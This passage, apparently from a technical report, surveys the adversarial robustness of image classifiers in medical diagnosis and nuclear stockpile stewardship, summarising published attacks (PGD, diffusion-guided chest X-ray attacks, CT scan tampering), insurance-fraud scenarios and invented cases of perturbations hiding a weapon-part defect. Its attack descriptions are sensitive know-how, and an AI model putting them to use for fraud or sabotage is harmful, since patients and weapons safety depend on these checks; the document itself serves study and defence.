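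Saxena and colleagues suggest that the problem arises in networks that cut a picture into small square patches, because local distortion disturbs every patch. They did not test this by changing the design. Some of the loss from flipping may not be error, because flipping a picture can change the right answer to a question about what is above or to the left of something, and the questions stayed the same. The results do show that scaling up open models has not removed the problem. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*. They studied six large vision networks from OpenAI and Meta, whose internal descriptions of a picture changed under everyday edits such as compression and contrast adjustment. Extra training on such edits made the networks more stable without making them less useful.

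### Training on the changes that matter

Where robustness to small perturbations does not fully carry over, networks can be trained on the larger changes themselves. This works for the changes in the training set but often not for similar ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier experiments in which training on one kind of blur did not help with other kinds. Zimmerli and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on photographs overlaid with half-transparent geometric patterns. The training made it robust to new patterns, but not to patterns in new colours. Six people with no special training classified similar pictures into ten classes and were right more than 93% of the time, even with the heaviest overlay.

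The designer therefore has to decide which changes to include. For brightness or rotation, a formula can produce them. For a change from sunshine to snow nobody has a formula, and Robey proposes to learn one from data. An image generator G takes a picture x and a short list of numbers δ, and returns the same scene under different conditions, with δ controlling how they differ. Training then follows the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues, with the generator in place of the norm ball:

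min over θ of the average, over training pairs (x, y), of [ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, G(x, δ), y) ]

Here Δ is the permitted range of δ. The trainer searches for the weather or lighting that produces the network's worst errors and trains the network on it. The perturbed image can be very far from the original in any norm, but the search is over a few numbers instead of thousands. Robey tried the method on traffic signs and other images, and also reused a generator learned from one dataset on others, which would avoid collecting new examples for every task.

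Training the generator requires pictures taken under both sets of conditions, so somebody must already have seen the new conditions. The generator must also not change the correct label. If a generator trained to add snow sometimes covers the object, the network will learn to give the object's label even when the object is no longer visible, which is the excessive insensitivity that Tramèr and colleagues found.

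LLNL (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory) described a related method, attribute-guided adversarial training, in 2021. The designer names the attributes that may vary and supplies functions that approximate their effect on a picture. The training program looks for new samples that extend the range of these attributes beyond the original data. Rushil Anirudh, one of the method's inventors, says that such a function "acts like a domain expert" by giving the model information about how simulated and real data differ. LLNL's example is a surveillance drone trained on forest fires that must now work over a snowy mountain. The method doesn't need pictures of snow because the function supplies what people know about it, but that knowledge has to be right. *Robust Deep Learning Models Against Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Attack* (2023) adds that changes to attributes usually lower accuracy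 less than pixel-level attacks do, especially when few attributes are valid for the pictures. Training on these changes may therefore leave other weaknesses untouched.

Sometimes the operator has images from the new conditions but no labels for them. Ćiprijanović, Kafkes and colleagues (2021), in *DeepAdversaries*, studied this with networks that classify galaxies as spiral, elliptical or merging. They trained on simulated images with the low noise of ten years of telescope observations and tested on images with the higher noise of a single year. An ordinary network was of little use on the noisier images. They then used domain adaptation, adding a term to the loss that penalised differences between the network's internal representations of the two sets. This raised accuracy on the noisier images by up to 23%. They also used single-pixel attacks to simulate dead camera pixels, cosmic rays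 and compression faults. Domain adaptation made these attacks harder, although the network had not been trained on them.

Each of these methods needs some advance knowledge of the change, in the form of a formula, an attribute or a set of sample pictures. LLNL separately lists "unknown transformations" among the variations that its scientific applications face. For those, an operator has to rely on robustness to known changes carrying over, and the experiments with blurs and coloured patterns suggest that it often does not.

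### Certificates for brightness, rotation and weather

Verifiers can prove robustness to much larger changes when a few numbers describe those changes. For example, brightening an image adds the same amount b to every pixel value, so a verifier can fix the original image and treat b as the only input. It then needs to check only the images along a line, rather than the whole norm ball containing them.

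Enough ordinary certificates can together cover a line of brightness changes. For an image with 150,528 values, changing the brightness shift b from −0.2 to 0.2 moves the image an L2 distance of about 155. A certificate with a radius of 0.25 covers a stretch of 0.5, so about 310 certificates placed end to end prove that the answer stays the same over the range, provided that each has a radius of at least 0.25 and all have the same label. A second parameter, such as contrast, could multiply the number by several hundred, so this approach soon becomes impractical as parameters are added.

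Rotation also has only one parameter, the angle, but its effect on the pixels is more complicated. Rotating a 224-pixel-wide picture by one degree moves its corners by almost three pixels, and each new pixel value is a mixture of several old ones. A verifier can split the range of angles into narrow slices and calculate the lowest and highest value that each pixel can take within each slice. Narrower slices give tighter bounds but take more computation. The certificate also depends on how the software mixes neighbouring pixels, which may not match what happens when a real camera tilts.

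For changes that no formula describes, Robey's thesis attaches the learned generator to the front of the classifier and verifies the two together over a range of δ. Generators often contain S-shaped functions, which are harder to bound with straight lines than ReLU, so the method starts with loose bounds and looks for a counterexample. If the counterexample exists only because the bounds are loose, the method tightens them where they failed and tries again. The experiments used small images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, so they do not show that the method would work on large ones.

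Such a certificate covers every picture that the generator can produce in the chosen range. It covers real fog or snow only if the generator can produce pictures that look like them, which can be checked only by comparing its pictures with real photographs.

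## What experiments show in medical diagnosis

Many of the image changes that robustness certificates cover poorly occur in hospitals, where scanners differ, patients move, and software compresses images before storing them. Errors there also do more harm than in most uses of image classifiers, and some people who handle the images stand to gain from a particular result.

### What a wrong answer costs

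Most diagnostic networks read images. Some put urgent scans at the top of a radiologist's worklist, some mark suspicious areas for a doctor to check, and a few make a diagnosis without a doctor. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first network that needs no clinician's input, a system that looks for eye disease caused by diabetes. The agency has since approved networks for breast-cancer screening, and *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* names Transpara and Mammoscreen as examples.

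A false negative can send a patient home with an untreated disease. A false positive leads to more tests, sometimes to surgery or drugs that the patient does not need, and takes staff away from other patients. Accuracy counts both errors equally, so in screening, where few people are ill, it can stay high even when a network misses many of them. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 women have breast cancer, and a network misses one of them and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy women, or about 50. A perturbation that made the network miss two more cancers would lower accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, while one that doubled the false alarms would lower it by about five points. A hospital therefore needs to know how often a network makes each kind of error.

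Doctors are likely to rely on AI more as it improves. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that its system MAI-DxO, which asks for the patient's history and orders tests step by step, correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard simulated cases, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult textbooks and the internet. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). The researchers will next try it on triage in a Boston emergency department, according to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026).

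These scores come from unaltered cases, so they do not measure robustness, which even a highly accurate network can lack.

### From scanner to network

A scan usually reaches a diagnostic network in four steps.

1. The scanner records raw measurements, and for CT and MRI a computer reconstructs an image from them.
2. The scanner stores the image in a file with the patient's details and sends it to the hospital's image archive, known as a PACS.
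3. A server in the hospital or in the cloud fetches the file, shrinks the image and rescales its brightness.
4. The network computes its scores, and the result goes to a worklist, a report or a doctor's screen.

Someone could alter the image at any of these steps. Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, mention image-processing systems and data in transit as possible points of tampering. They expect the threat to grow as hospitals connect networks to archives and cloud services. An attacker who controlled one such point might not need to compute a new perturbation for each patient. *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* describes universal perturbations, which are fixed patterns that can fool a network when added to any input.

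For *CT-GAN*, Mirsky and others (2019) intercepted and altered CT scans on a hospital's working network, with the hospital's permission. Their program could insert or remove signs of lung cancer. Three radiologists who did not know about the tampering diagnosed cancer in 99% of the scans with inserted tumours, and found no cancer in 94% of those with tumours removed. These forgeries changed what a person sees, so they were not adversarial perturbations, but they show that an attacker with this much access can deceive the doctor too. A subtle perturbation is more useful to someone who wants to change the network's answer without changing what the doctor sees.

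### Attacks on eye, chest and skin images

The best-known medical experiments copied three early successes of deep learning. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2018) used public medical images to further train ResNet-50 networks that had been pretrained on ImageNet. They trained one network to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, one to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and one to detect melanoma in photographs of moles. The networks classified roughly 88% to 95% of unaltered images correctly. PGD with full access to the weights reduced accuracy to zero on all three tasks. Perturbations made on a separately trained network and then transferred reduced it to below 40% on each.

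Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, presented these results to doctors and lawyers using a picture of a harmless mole. The network classified the mole as benign with more than 99% confidence, and after an invisible perturbation it classified the mole as malignant with 100% confidence. They stress that such noise has a "near-zero probability of occurring by chance", but this applies to computed noise and not to every change that can fool a network. They also describe rotating the image to a specific angle as an effective attack, and a dermatologist may hold the camera at any angle.

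Some features of medical imaging help an attacker. Hospitals take images in standard positions with standard exposures, so a perturbation does not have to work under varied light and viewpoints, as one on a road sign does. Finlayson, Chung and colleagues found that nearly all the successful published methods used one of a few network designs, which makes a perturbation made for one network more likely to fool another. Specialists often disagree about borderline cases, so a reviewer may be unable to say that a changed answer is wrong. Hospitals are also slow to replace software. In 2013, most US hospitals still used a disease coding system from 1978.

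Many later studies report large losses of accuracy, but some of them used visible changes. *Digital Watermarking as an Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Analysis* lists an attack on mammograms that lowered accuracy by up to 30%. A structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images, fell below 0.2 in that experiment, so a person would have seen the changes. In another study the paper lists, the one-step gradient-sign attack lowered accuracy on lung scans by 36%, while changing a single pixel lowered it by only 2% to 3%.

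### Who would gain from a wrong diagnosis

The strongest motive is money. The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on health care in 2016, and one estimate put the cost of medical fraud in 2011 as high as $272 billion. Some providers already practise "upcoding", which means billing for a more expensive service than the one they performed. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues describe how this could lead to adversarial perturbations:

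1. An insurer refuses to pay for the removal of a mole unless a network classifies it as melanoma.
2. A dishonest clinic sends a photograph of another patient's melanoma.
3. The insurer starts checking that each image belongs to the right patient, which is possible because skin, retinas and X-rays are often as distinctive as fingerprints.
4. The clinic perturbs an image of the right patient, which changes the network's answer but still passes the identity check.

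*Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence* applies the argument to eye care, where official guidelines can oblige insurers to pay for a procedure once a patient meets set criteria. Drug companies could have a larger incentive, since cancer drugs in one study had earned a median of $1.67 billion four years after approval. If a regulator let a network judge whether scans improved after treatment, a company could perturb the later scans to make a drug look effective. The motive could also be to help a patient, as when a doctor who is sure that a patient needs a strong painkiller words the medical record so that an insurer's risk model approves it.

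In the insurance example, the clinic knows the true diagnosis, so the patient may receive the treatment the doctor had already chosen. The main harm is a false bill and a false entry in the patient's record. A rigged drug trial could injure many more people, because other doctors would prescribe the drug in good faith. Both examples depend on institutions giving a network authority over payment or approval, and on easier fraud no longer working. Upcoding requires no knowledge of gradients, so Gilmer and colleagues' argument about attackers with simpler options also applies.

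Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues wrote in 2019 that nobody had yet found a sophisticated adversarial attack in health care. In 2026, Pal and colleagues still describe the deliberate suppression of a diagnosis as theoretically possible. The evidence described here for attacks on diagnostic networks comes from researchers' experiments, not from a confirmed crime. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues suggest storing a digital fingerprint of each image when the scanner captures it. A later mismatch would reveal that the file had changed, but the fingerprint would not expose tampering from before it was made.

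### Heart tracings and mammograms

An electrocardiogram records the heart's electrical activity as a smooth line. Ordinary attacks make this line jagged in ways that no heart could produce, so a doctor might notice them. Han and others (2020), in *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack*, avoided this by smoothing the perturbation during the search. They attacked a network that detects irregular heart rhythms from a single pair of electrodes, the kind of recording that consumer devices make. The attack made the network misclassify 74% of the tracings it had originally classified correctly. Han and others also produced new adversarial tracings by combining and altering known ones. An adversarial tracing can therefore remain adversarial after small changes, though this does not mean that ordinary electrical noise would produce one.

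In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety under attacks of adversarial images*, Zhou and others (2021) used an image generator to change the parts of mammograms that matter for diagnosis. The altered images made a diagnostic network give the wrong answer in 69.1% of the cases it had first got right. Five breast radiologists then tried to spot the altered mammograms, and identified between 29% and 71% of them.

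That range is too wide for a hospital to rely on any one reader to detect tampering. But a radiologist who misses tampering can still diagnose the patient correctly if the change does not affect the signs of disease. The generator in this study did alter those signs, so its images are more like the forged CT scans than the mole image with invisible noise.

### Scans that a network reconstructs

A perturbation can also do harm before the image reaches a diagnostic network. MRI scanners take a long time to collect a full set of measurements, so hospitals want to collect fewer and use a network to fill in the rest. If x is the true image and A describes the measurement, the scanner records y = Ax, and a reconstruction network Φ estimates x from y.

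The difficulty arises when y contains fewer numbers than x. Some changes z to the image then leave almost no trace in the measurements, which means that Az is much smaller than z. Suppose that z is a small tumour. A network that correctly reconstructs the image both with and without the tumour has to turn a difference of size ‖Az‖ in the measurements into one of size ‖z‖ in the image. Its Lipschitz constant is therefore at least

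‖z‖ / ‖Az‖

Suppose a tumour has an L2 norm of 5 in the image and 0.05 in the measurements, a ratio of 100. A measurement error of 0.05 in the right direction could then add the tumour to a healthy patient's scan or remove it from a sick patient's. A more stable network would avoid this but would miss some real tumours. This trade-off comes from the missing measurements, so better training cannot remove it, and older reconstruction methods face it too.

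Antun and others (2020) tested six image reconstruction networks in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction and the potential costs of AI*. Almost invisible perturbations caused severe artefacts in the reconstructed images, and some small details representing possible tumours blurred or disappeared. Some networks even did worse when given more measurements than they had trained on.

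Genzel, Macdonald and März reached a more favourable conclusion in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks – Robustness Included?* (2020). They computed worst-case perturbations for several standard networks and for total-variation minimisation, an older method with proven stability, and found that the networks were about as resistant. So the severe failures Antun and others found do not affect every network, though they can occur in networks that produce good images from ordinary measurements.

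An error in image reconstruction affects both the doctor and any diagnostic network that uses the image. A radiologist can still see the patient's lungs in a perturbed X-ray, but has no correct image to consult if an MRI scan is badly reconstructed.

### Chest X-rays altered with a diffusion model

Recent work has moved beyond small changes to each pixel. Pal and colleagues altered chest X-rays with Stable Diffusion, an image generator that works by removing noise. The attack starts from a real X-ray and the prompt "chest X-ray image of t pathology", where t is a made-up word with no meaning yet.

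1. Compress the X-ray into a shorter list of numbers and add noise to them.
2. Let the generator remove the noise, guided by the prompt, and turn the result back into an image.
3. Give this image to the diagnostic network and compute how far the answer is from the wrong answer the attacker wants.
4. Adjust the encoding of the prompt to reduce that distance, leaving the generator and the diagnostic network unchanged, and repeat.
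5. Of the images that fool the network, keep the one closest to the original.

The result is not restricted to a norm ball, so pixel values may change by much more than 8/255. The generator's training is supposed to keep the image looking like a plausible X-ray.

Pal and colleagues measured the damage with AUROC, the chance that a network scores a random scan with the disease higher than a random scan without it. A perfect network has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. They tested three network designs on atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and on a larger task with 15 possible diseases.

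| Task and network | Unaltered | One-step attack | PGD | Diffusion attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis, DenseNet | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Atelectasis, ResNet | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Atelectasis, EfficientNet | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| 15 diseases, DenseNet | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| 15 diseases, ResNet | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 15 diseases, EfficientNet | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

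The diffusion attack did the most damage in every row of the table and kept the images closest to the originals. But the pixel attacks look weak. PGD takes many small steps and normally does more damage than a single-step attack, yet it did less in three of the six rows. The 2018 PGD attack also reduced accuracy on chest X-rays to zero. The table therefore does not establish that diffusion attacks are stronger than well-tuned pixel attacks. Pal and colleagues also report no score for X-rays that passed through the generator without an attack, so some of the diffusion attack's damage may come from compressing and rebuilding the images alone.

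A clinician compared the altered X-rays with the originals. The diagnosis stayed the same for 95.9% of the atelectasis images but only 73.8% of the images in the 15-disease task. In the other 26.2%, the attack may have changed the visible disease, so a network's changed answer may have been correct. The atelectasis result is therefore better evidence that a network can fail on an X-ray that a doctor still reads the same way. Pal and colleagues call the clinician's assessment initial and want several radiologists to repeat it.

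Defences recovered little of the lost performance. For EfficientNet on the larger task, smoothing the attacked image raised AUROC from 0.44 to 0.46, as did JPEG compression. Adversarial training with a large share of attacked images raised it to 0.54, about a quarter of the way back to the original 0.80.

### A network that helps to set the radiation dose

Adversarial training worked much better in a study of CT scans. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (Balli, Stendardo and colleagues, 2026) tested a network that judges image quality instead of diagnosing patients. Hospitals want the lowest radiation dose that still gives a usable image. To find it, they can use several doses to scan a plastic block that contains small cylinders, then ask people how clearly they see the cylinders. The network imitates their ratings. It gives a confidence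 score from 0 to 3 that a cylinder is present and marks the cylinder's location.

An error in the network's ratings could affect every patient scanned with the chosen settings. If the network overrates faint images, the hospital may choose a dose too low to show small tumours. If it underrates them, patients receive more radiation than they need.

One-step attacks changed the confidence rating in up to about 75% of cases with perturbations that were still invisible. A slower attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that works, succeeded in 52% of cases. After adversarial training, it succeeded in only 7%, and the network agreed with human observers as well as before. In contrast, Mouton and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced accuracy on clean retinal scans by about ten percentage points. A plain cylinder in a plastic block has few fine details that a network could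 exploit, which may be why adversarial training did not reduce the network's agreement with human observers here.

The 7% probably understates the remaining weakness. An attack that can use a perturbation of any size should eventually fool almost any undefended network, but this one failed nearly half the time on a network that one-step attacks fooled more often, probably because its search was failing. After adversarial training, one-step attacks still succeeded up to about 60% of the time at a perturbation budget of about 0.1.

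Training methods may explain some of the difference between the two studies. Pal and colleagues added attacked images to the training set in advance. Balli and colleagues tried a similar approach, found that it did not improve robustness, and switched to generating new attacks against the network as it trained, as Mądry and colleagues do. A hospital told that a supplier used adversarial training should therefore ask which of these two methods it was.

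### Whether routine artefacts do the same damage

In *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, Gabriel and Yusuf (2026) audited DenseNet121, a common design for reading chest X-rays, with Nigerian clinics in mind. The network had to distinguish COVID-19, other pneumonia and healthy lungs. On 150 test images, a one-step attack with a perturbation budget of 0.021 lowered accuracy from 89.3% to 62.0%. The network correctly classified 21 of the 50 healthy patients, down from 39 before the attack.

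A budget of 0.021 allows each pixel value to change by about 2% of its range, or five steps out of 255. Gabriel and Yusuf point out that scanner calibration, JPEG compression and transmission errors can cause changes of a similar size. They infer that clinical networks "may already be operating in their adversarial danger zone" in routine use.

This inference compares the sizes of the changes but ignores their directions. The attack moves every pixel value in the direction that most increases the loss, which a scanner has no reason to do. How far a real artefact shares the attack's direction can be measured. If gᵢ is the slope of the loss in pixel value i, and δᵢ is the change that the artefact makes to that value, then

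alignment = (g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ) / (ε × (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|))

is the artefact's effect on the loss as a share of the attack's effect, as long as the loss is roughly a straight line. The alignment is 1 for the one-step attack and negative for a change that helps the network.

The alignment of random noise is close to zero. An X-ray is grey, so a network designed for colour photographs receives three copies of the same 224 × 224 image. An artefact in the X-ray changes all three copies alike, which leaves 50,176 independent values. If the slopes have similar sizes, the alignment of random noise is typically no more than 1/√50,176, or 1/224. Even if a few sensitive pixels made the alignment ten times larger, the noise would have less than 5% of the attack's effect.

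Shrinking the image weakens random noise further. A full-size chest X-ray may be 2,900 pixels wide, so each value the network receives summarises a block of about 13 × 13 pixels. If the software averages each block, independent noise falls to a thirteenth of its size, while a coordinated change is not reduced.

Real artefacts, however, are not purely random. A calibration error can brighten the whole image, and JPEG errors are concentrated around edges, where a network may also be sensitive. Their alignment could be well above 1/224, but this would have to be measured. Anyone with the network's weights could do this using a scan and its compressed copy, or two scans of the same plastic block from different machines. Gabriel and Yusuf had the weights but report no test with random noise or real artefacts.

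Some of their own results count against the inference. They tried to counter the attack by flipping each attacked image or moving it by up to five pixels, then taking a majority vote over the predictions for five such copies. These alterations change many pixel values by much more than 2%, yet accuracy rose from 61.3% to 72.7%. Voting may explain part of the gain, but large changes in no particular direction clearly did not have the attack's effect. Pal and colleagues provide similar but weak evidence from chest X-rays. JPEG compression, one of the artefacts that Gabriel and Yusuf name, slightly improved the networks' results for all four kinds of attacked image. However, the attacks had already reduced the networks' accuracy almost to chance, and Pal and colleagues give no figure for compressed, unattacked X-rays.

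Gabriel and Yusuf also blurred the attacked images, and accuracy fell to 34.7%, barely better than guessing among three classes. They conclude that blurring destroys useful detail and leaves the attack in place. But they do not report accuracy for blurred images without an attack. If blur alone caused most of the fall, that would be more worrying for patients than the attack, since images blur whenever someone moves.

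The audit's network was trained on only 600 images, so a product trained on many thousands might be sturdier. But the one-step attack is weak, and 0.021 was the smallest budget tested, so a stronger attack would probably succeed with even smaller changes. The audit is good evidence that this network is fragile against an attacker, but it does not show that routine artefacts of the same size endanger patients.

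### Blur and brightness

Natural corruptions can still seriously reduce accuracy when they are large enough. In *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) tested two networks on images of bowel tissue in nine classes. They drew corruptions at random and measured how often the networks still gave the right answer. ResNet-18 correctly classified 90.7% of clean images, but only 40.2% under motion blur, 66.0% under poor focus, and 62.8% and 76.8% under two kinds of brightness change. ResNet-50, the larger network, was more accurate on clean images but hardly better under motion blur, at 40.7%.

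Zhang and colleagues argue that such a test suits medicine better than a search for the worst case, because equipment wears out and cameras lose focus without any attacker. The result depends on how strong the corruptions are, which Zhang and colleagues do not state. Motion blur may therefore have changed the images by far more than 0.021, so the figures do not support the audit's inference. The figures also do not show how often a clinic produces images this blurred, so they do not establish the error rate a patient would face.

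### New hospitals and new scanners

Researchers have documented large losses of accuracy on unaltered images. Zech and others (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American institutions and tested them on X-rays from a third (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*). AUROC fell from 0.931 on new X-rays from the first two institutions to 0.815 on those from the third.

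The networks could also identify with almost perfect accuracy which institution an X-ray came from. This could serve as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia, because about 34% of the X-rays from one institution showed pneumonia, compared with only about 1% of those from the other. Ranking patients by institution alone gave an AUROC of 0.861, but this shortcut is useless at a new hospital.

Diagnostic networks can also make many more errors when the scanner or hospital changes. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw and others, 2018) describes a system that reads three-dimensional eye scans and advises how urgently a patient needs treatment. Its error rate was 5.5% on scans from the machine used in training and 46.6% on scans from another manufacturer's machine. In the WILDS collection of tests (Koh, Sagawa and others, 2021), a standard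 network that looked for tumour tissue on slides was right 93.2% of the time at the hospitals that supplied its training slides and 70.3% of the time at a new one.

Language can also differ between clinics. Gabriel and Yusuf gave two language models 20 short case descriptions, each written in both standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. Llama 3.1's accuracy fell from 80% in English to 65% in Pidgin, and that of NatLAS, a model made for Nigerian languages, fell from 85% to 55%. The larger drop is a difference of only six cases, so the exact figures mean little. Still, the change of language lowered accuracy without anyone having to compute a perturbation.

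| Change | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| PGD attack on eye, chest and skin images | 88% to 95% | 0% |
| One-step attack on chest X-rays, budget 0.021 | 89.3% | 62.0% |
| Random motion blur on bowel tissue | 90.7% | 40.2% |
| New hospital, tissue slides | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| New make of eye scanner | 94.5% | 53.4% |
| Nigerian Pidgin instead of English, NatLAS | 85% | 55% |

The tasks and networks differ, so the rows can be compared only roughly. A strong attack raises the error rate on the images it alters more than any other change in the table does. But a new scanner affects every patient scanned with it, while an attack affects only the patients whose images someone has altered. In the tissue test, the network made about 23 more errors per 100 slides at the new hospital than at the original hospitals. An attacker who could reverse every correct answer would have to alter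 about a quarter of the slides at the original hospitals to cause that many additional errors.

A hospital can also find and correct this kind of loss more easily. It can test a network on a few hundred of its own labelled scans before relying on it, and the errors will show up in an ordinary accuracy figure. When De Fauw and others used examples from the new machine to retrain the part of their system that interprets the raw scan, the error rate on that machine's scans fell from 46.6% to 3.4%.

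## What is known about the risk in nuclear stockpile stewardship

The United States stopped nuclear explosive testing in 1992, so its nuclear weapons laboratories have no set of cases comparable to the few hundred diagnosed scans a hospital can use to check a diagnostic network. Scientists now judge the weapons by computer simulation, experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, records of the old tests and inspection of ageing parts. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, runs this stewardship programme mainly through the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories.

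Testing could in principle resume. In late 2025 President Trump directed the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear whether this meant nuclear explosions or only missile tests, as Lewis and Stein discuss in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (2025). On 30 September 2026, NNSA carried out an underground experiment in Nevada with chemical explosives to improve the detection of other countries' small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026).

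Without a full nuclear test, engineers can only partly check a network's answer. They can run the simulation that the network imitates, fire a laser at a small target or measure a component again. A network trained on simulations can also match them perfectly and reproduce their errors.

### Where the laboratories use networks

NNSA's plans are in a strategy by Ahrens, Debardeleben and colleagues (2023), *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Deterrence Strategy*. They cover most of a warhead's life:

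- Surrogate models can replace slow simulations. Some run up to a thousand times faster, with a limited loss of accuracy, so designers can compare many more options.
- In manufacturing, networks could screen materials and parts for defects, much as they screen medical images. NNSA often needs small numbers of unique parts, and the failure of any one of them can be catastrophic.
- In surveillance, the inspection of weapons already in the stockpile, networks could compare measurements of a component with its digital twin, a computer model of that component, and flag defects or forecast ageing.
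- In materials research, networks could predict the properties of new materials, such as safer high explosives.

In a related use, surrogates can help design fusion experiments at Livermore's National Ignition Facility, which fires lasers at small targets to recreate some of the conditions inside a nuclear weapon.

It is harder to tell which of these uses are routine. According to the Department of Energy's *AI* page, surrogates already speed up stewardship simulations. But in SIGNAL Media's *The LLNL Recruits Emerging Technologies for Nuclear Missile Modernization*, Brad Wallin, Livermore's deputy director for strategic deterrence, described AI on the El Capitan supercomputer as "something we're just jumping into now". El Capitan already runs conventional simulations for classified design and assessment work.

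The clearest public example is Aires Tide, a vehicle that measures the heat and vibration a weapon would meet on its way to a target. NNSA (2026) announced it in June, after two drop tests in Utah. AI tools helped design the vehicle's internal structure, including sensor placement, and improve its resistance to heat and stress. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests*, the work took five months instead of about two years, and the vehicle is a demonstrator not intended for production. Engineers could also test it in flight, which they cannot do with the nuclear part of a warhead.

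Ahrens and colleagues acknowledge that NNSA has to meet stricter standards than most of industry. Until questions of trust (bias, interpretability and explainability) are settled, they want high-consequence decisions to rely only on validated solutions or on a process that keeps a person involved. They do not list adversarial perturbations among these questions, although a worst-case test would fit within the verification work they propose.

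### Stewardship is separate from decisions to use weapons

A network that estimates how a component ages has no part in detecting an attack or ordering a launch. In *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, NNSA administrator Williams (2026) distinguishes designing and building warheads, where AI can help, from using them, which only the president can order. Similarly, the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* puts the operational risk of modelling warhead ageing below that of AI in early warning or decision support, where people may have to act within minutes.

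Stewardship errors usually leave more time for checking. They can also last longer, and one mistaken judgement about a material or design could affect every weapon that uses it. The weapons' owners might then overestimate their reliability or replace parts that are sound.

### Illustration: a radiograph that hides a defect

The following hypothetical case, with invented numbers, shows how a small change to a radiograph, an X-ray image of a part, could matter.

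1. A laboratory X-rays an ageing component that contains a small void. The image has one million pixel values, each between 0 and 1.
2. A network puts the probability of a defect at 92%. The laboratory sends every part that scores above 10% to a specialist.
3. Before the network receives the image, someone changes each pixel value by 2/255 in the direction that lowers the defect score.
4. The score is the logarithm of the odds of a defect, and its slopes have an average size of 0.0006. If the score behaves like a straight line, it falls by 1,000,000 × 0.0006 × 2/255, or about 4.7.
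5. The probability drops to about 9%, the part passes, and no specialist opens the image.

Random changes of the same size would typically move the score by only 0.005. The void is still visible in the altered image, and a specialist who looked would have a good chance of finding it, so the harm comes from letting the network decide which images people examine.

A second radiograph from another angle would be an independent check if the attacker could not alter it too. So would an ultrasound scan or a comparison with a protected copy of the original file. Specialists could also examine a random tenth of the parts that pass. If 20 altered parts had passed, this would have an 88% chance of catching at least one. With three altered parts, the chance is only 27%, so sampling works poorly for NNSA's small batches.

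### Illustration: a prediction that crosses a safety margin

In this second invented case, a surrogate predicts the stress on a component from 100 measurements of its shape and material. Engineers reject the component if the stress exceeds 100 units. With the true measurements, both the surrogate and the full simulation give 103, so engineers should reject it.

Suppose the surrogate's prediction changes by 10 units, on average, when one measurement moves across its whole range. Someone alters all 100 measurements by 0.5% of their range, each in the direction that lowers the prediction. The prediction falls by 100 × 10 × 0.005 = 5 units, to 98, and the component passes.

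An engineer might run the full simulation on the same measurements as a check. Whether this works depends on how much the true answer has moved. Write f for the surrogate, G for the simulation, x for the true measurements and δ for the alteration. The error in the prediction then has two parts:

f(x + δ) − G(x) = [f(x + δ) − G(x + δ)] + [G(x + δ) − G(x)]

The first bracketed term is the surrogate's own error on the altered measurements. The second is the error that the alterations would cause even if the surrogate were perfect.

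| | Mostly surrogate error | Mostly false data |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate, altered measurements | 98 | 98 |
| Simulation, altered measurements | 102 | 99 |
| Simulation, true measurements | 103 | 103 |
| Does rerunning the simulation expose the error? | Yes | No |

When false data cause most of the error, the simulation confirms the wrong decision, so someone has to measure the component again with a different instrument. Neither the simulation nor the second measurement would reveal a mistake in the simulation itself, which takes an experiment to find.

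### Who or what could change the input

NNSA already treats sabotage as a threat to the weapons. Its Nuclear Enterprise Assurance programme, described in a short NNSA guide to its cyber strategy, aims to prevent, detect or limit subversion from a weapon's design to its retirement. According to the guide, many US weapons date from the 1970s and 1980s and contain little digital technology, so replacing old parts with new ones brings new risks. The guide also covers the physical systems used to design, build and test components, where a false image or measurement could enter.

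An insider may be able to alter files and may also have the network's weights, which would make a perturbation much easier to compute. Keeping the original measurements in separate custody would make this harder, because one person could not then change both the input and the record. A supplier could tamper with an inspection machine, its software or a network before delivery. Comparing the results with those from another supplier's equipment would help, unless both shared the same flawed component.

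Williams writes that the laboratories ran the commercial AI model behind Aires Tide on classified computers with no outside network connection. This keeps most outsiders away from the model, but it does not remove threats from insiders or suppliers.

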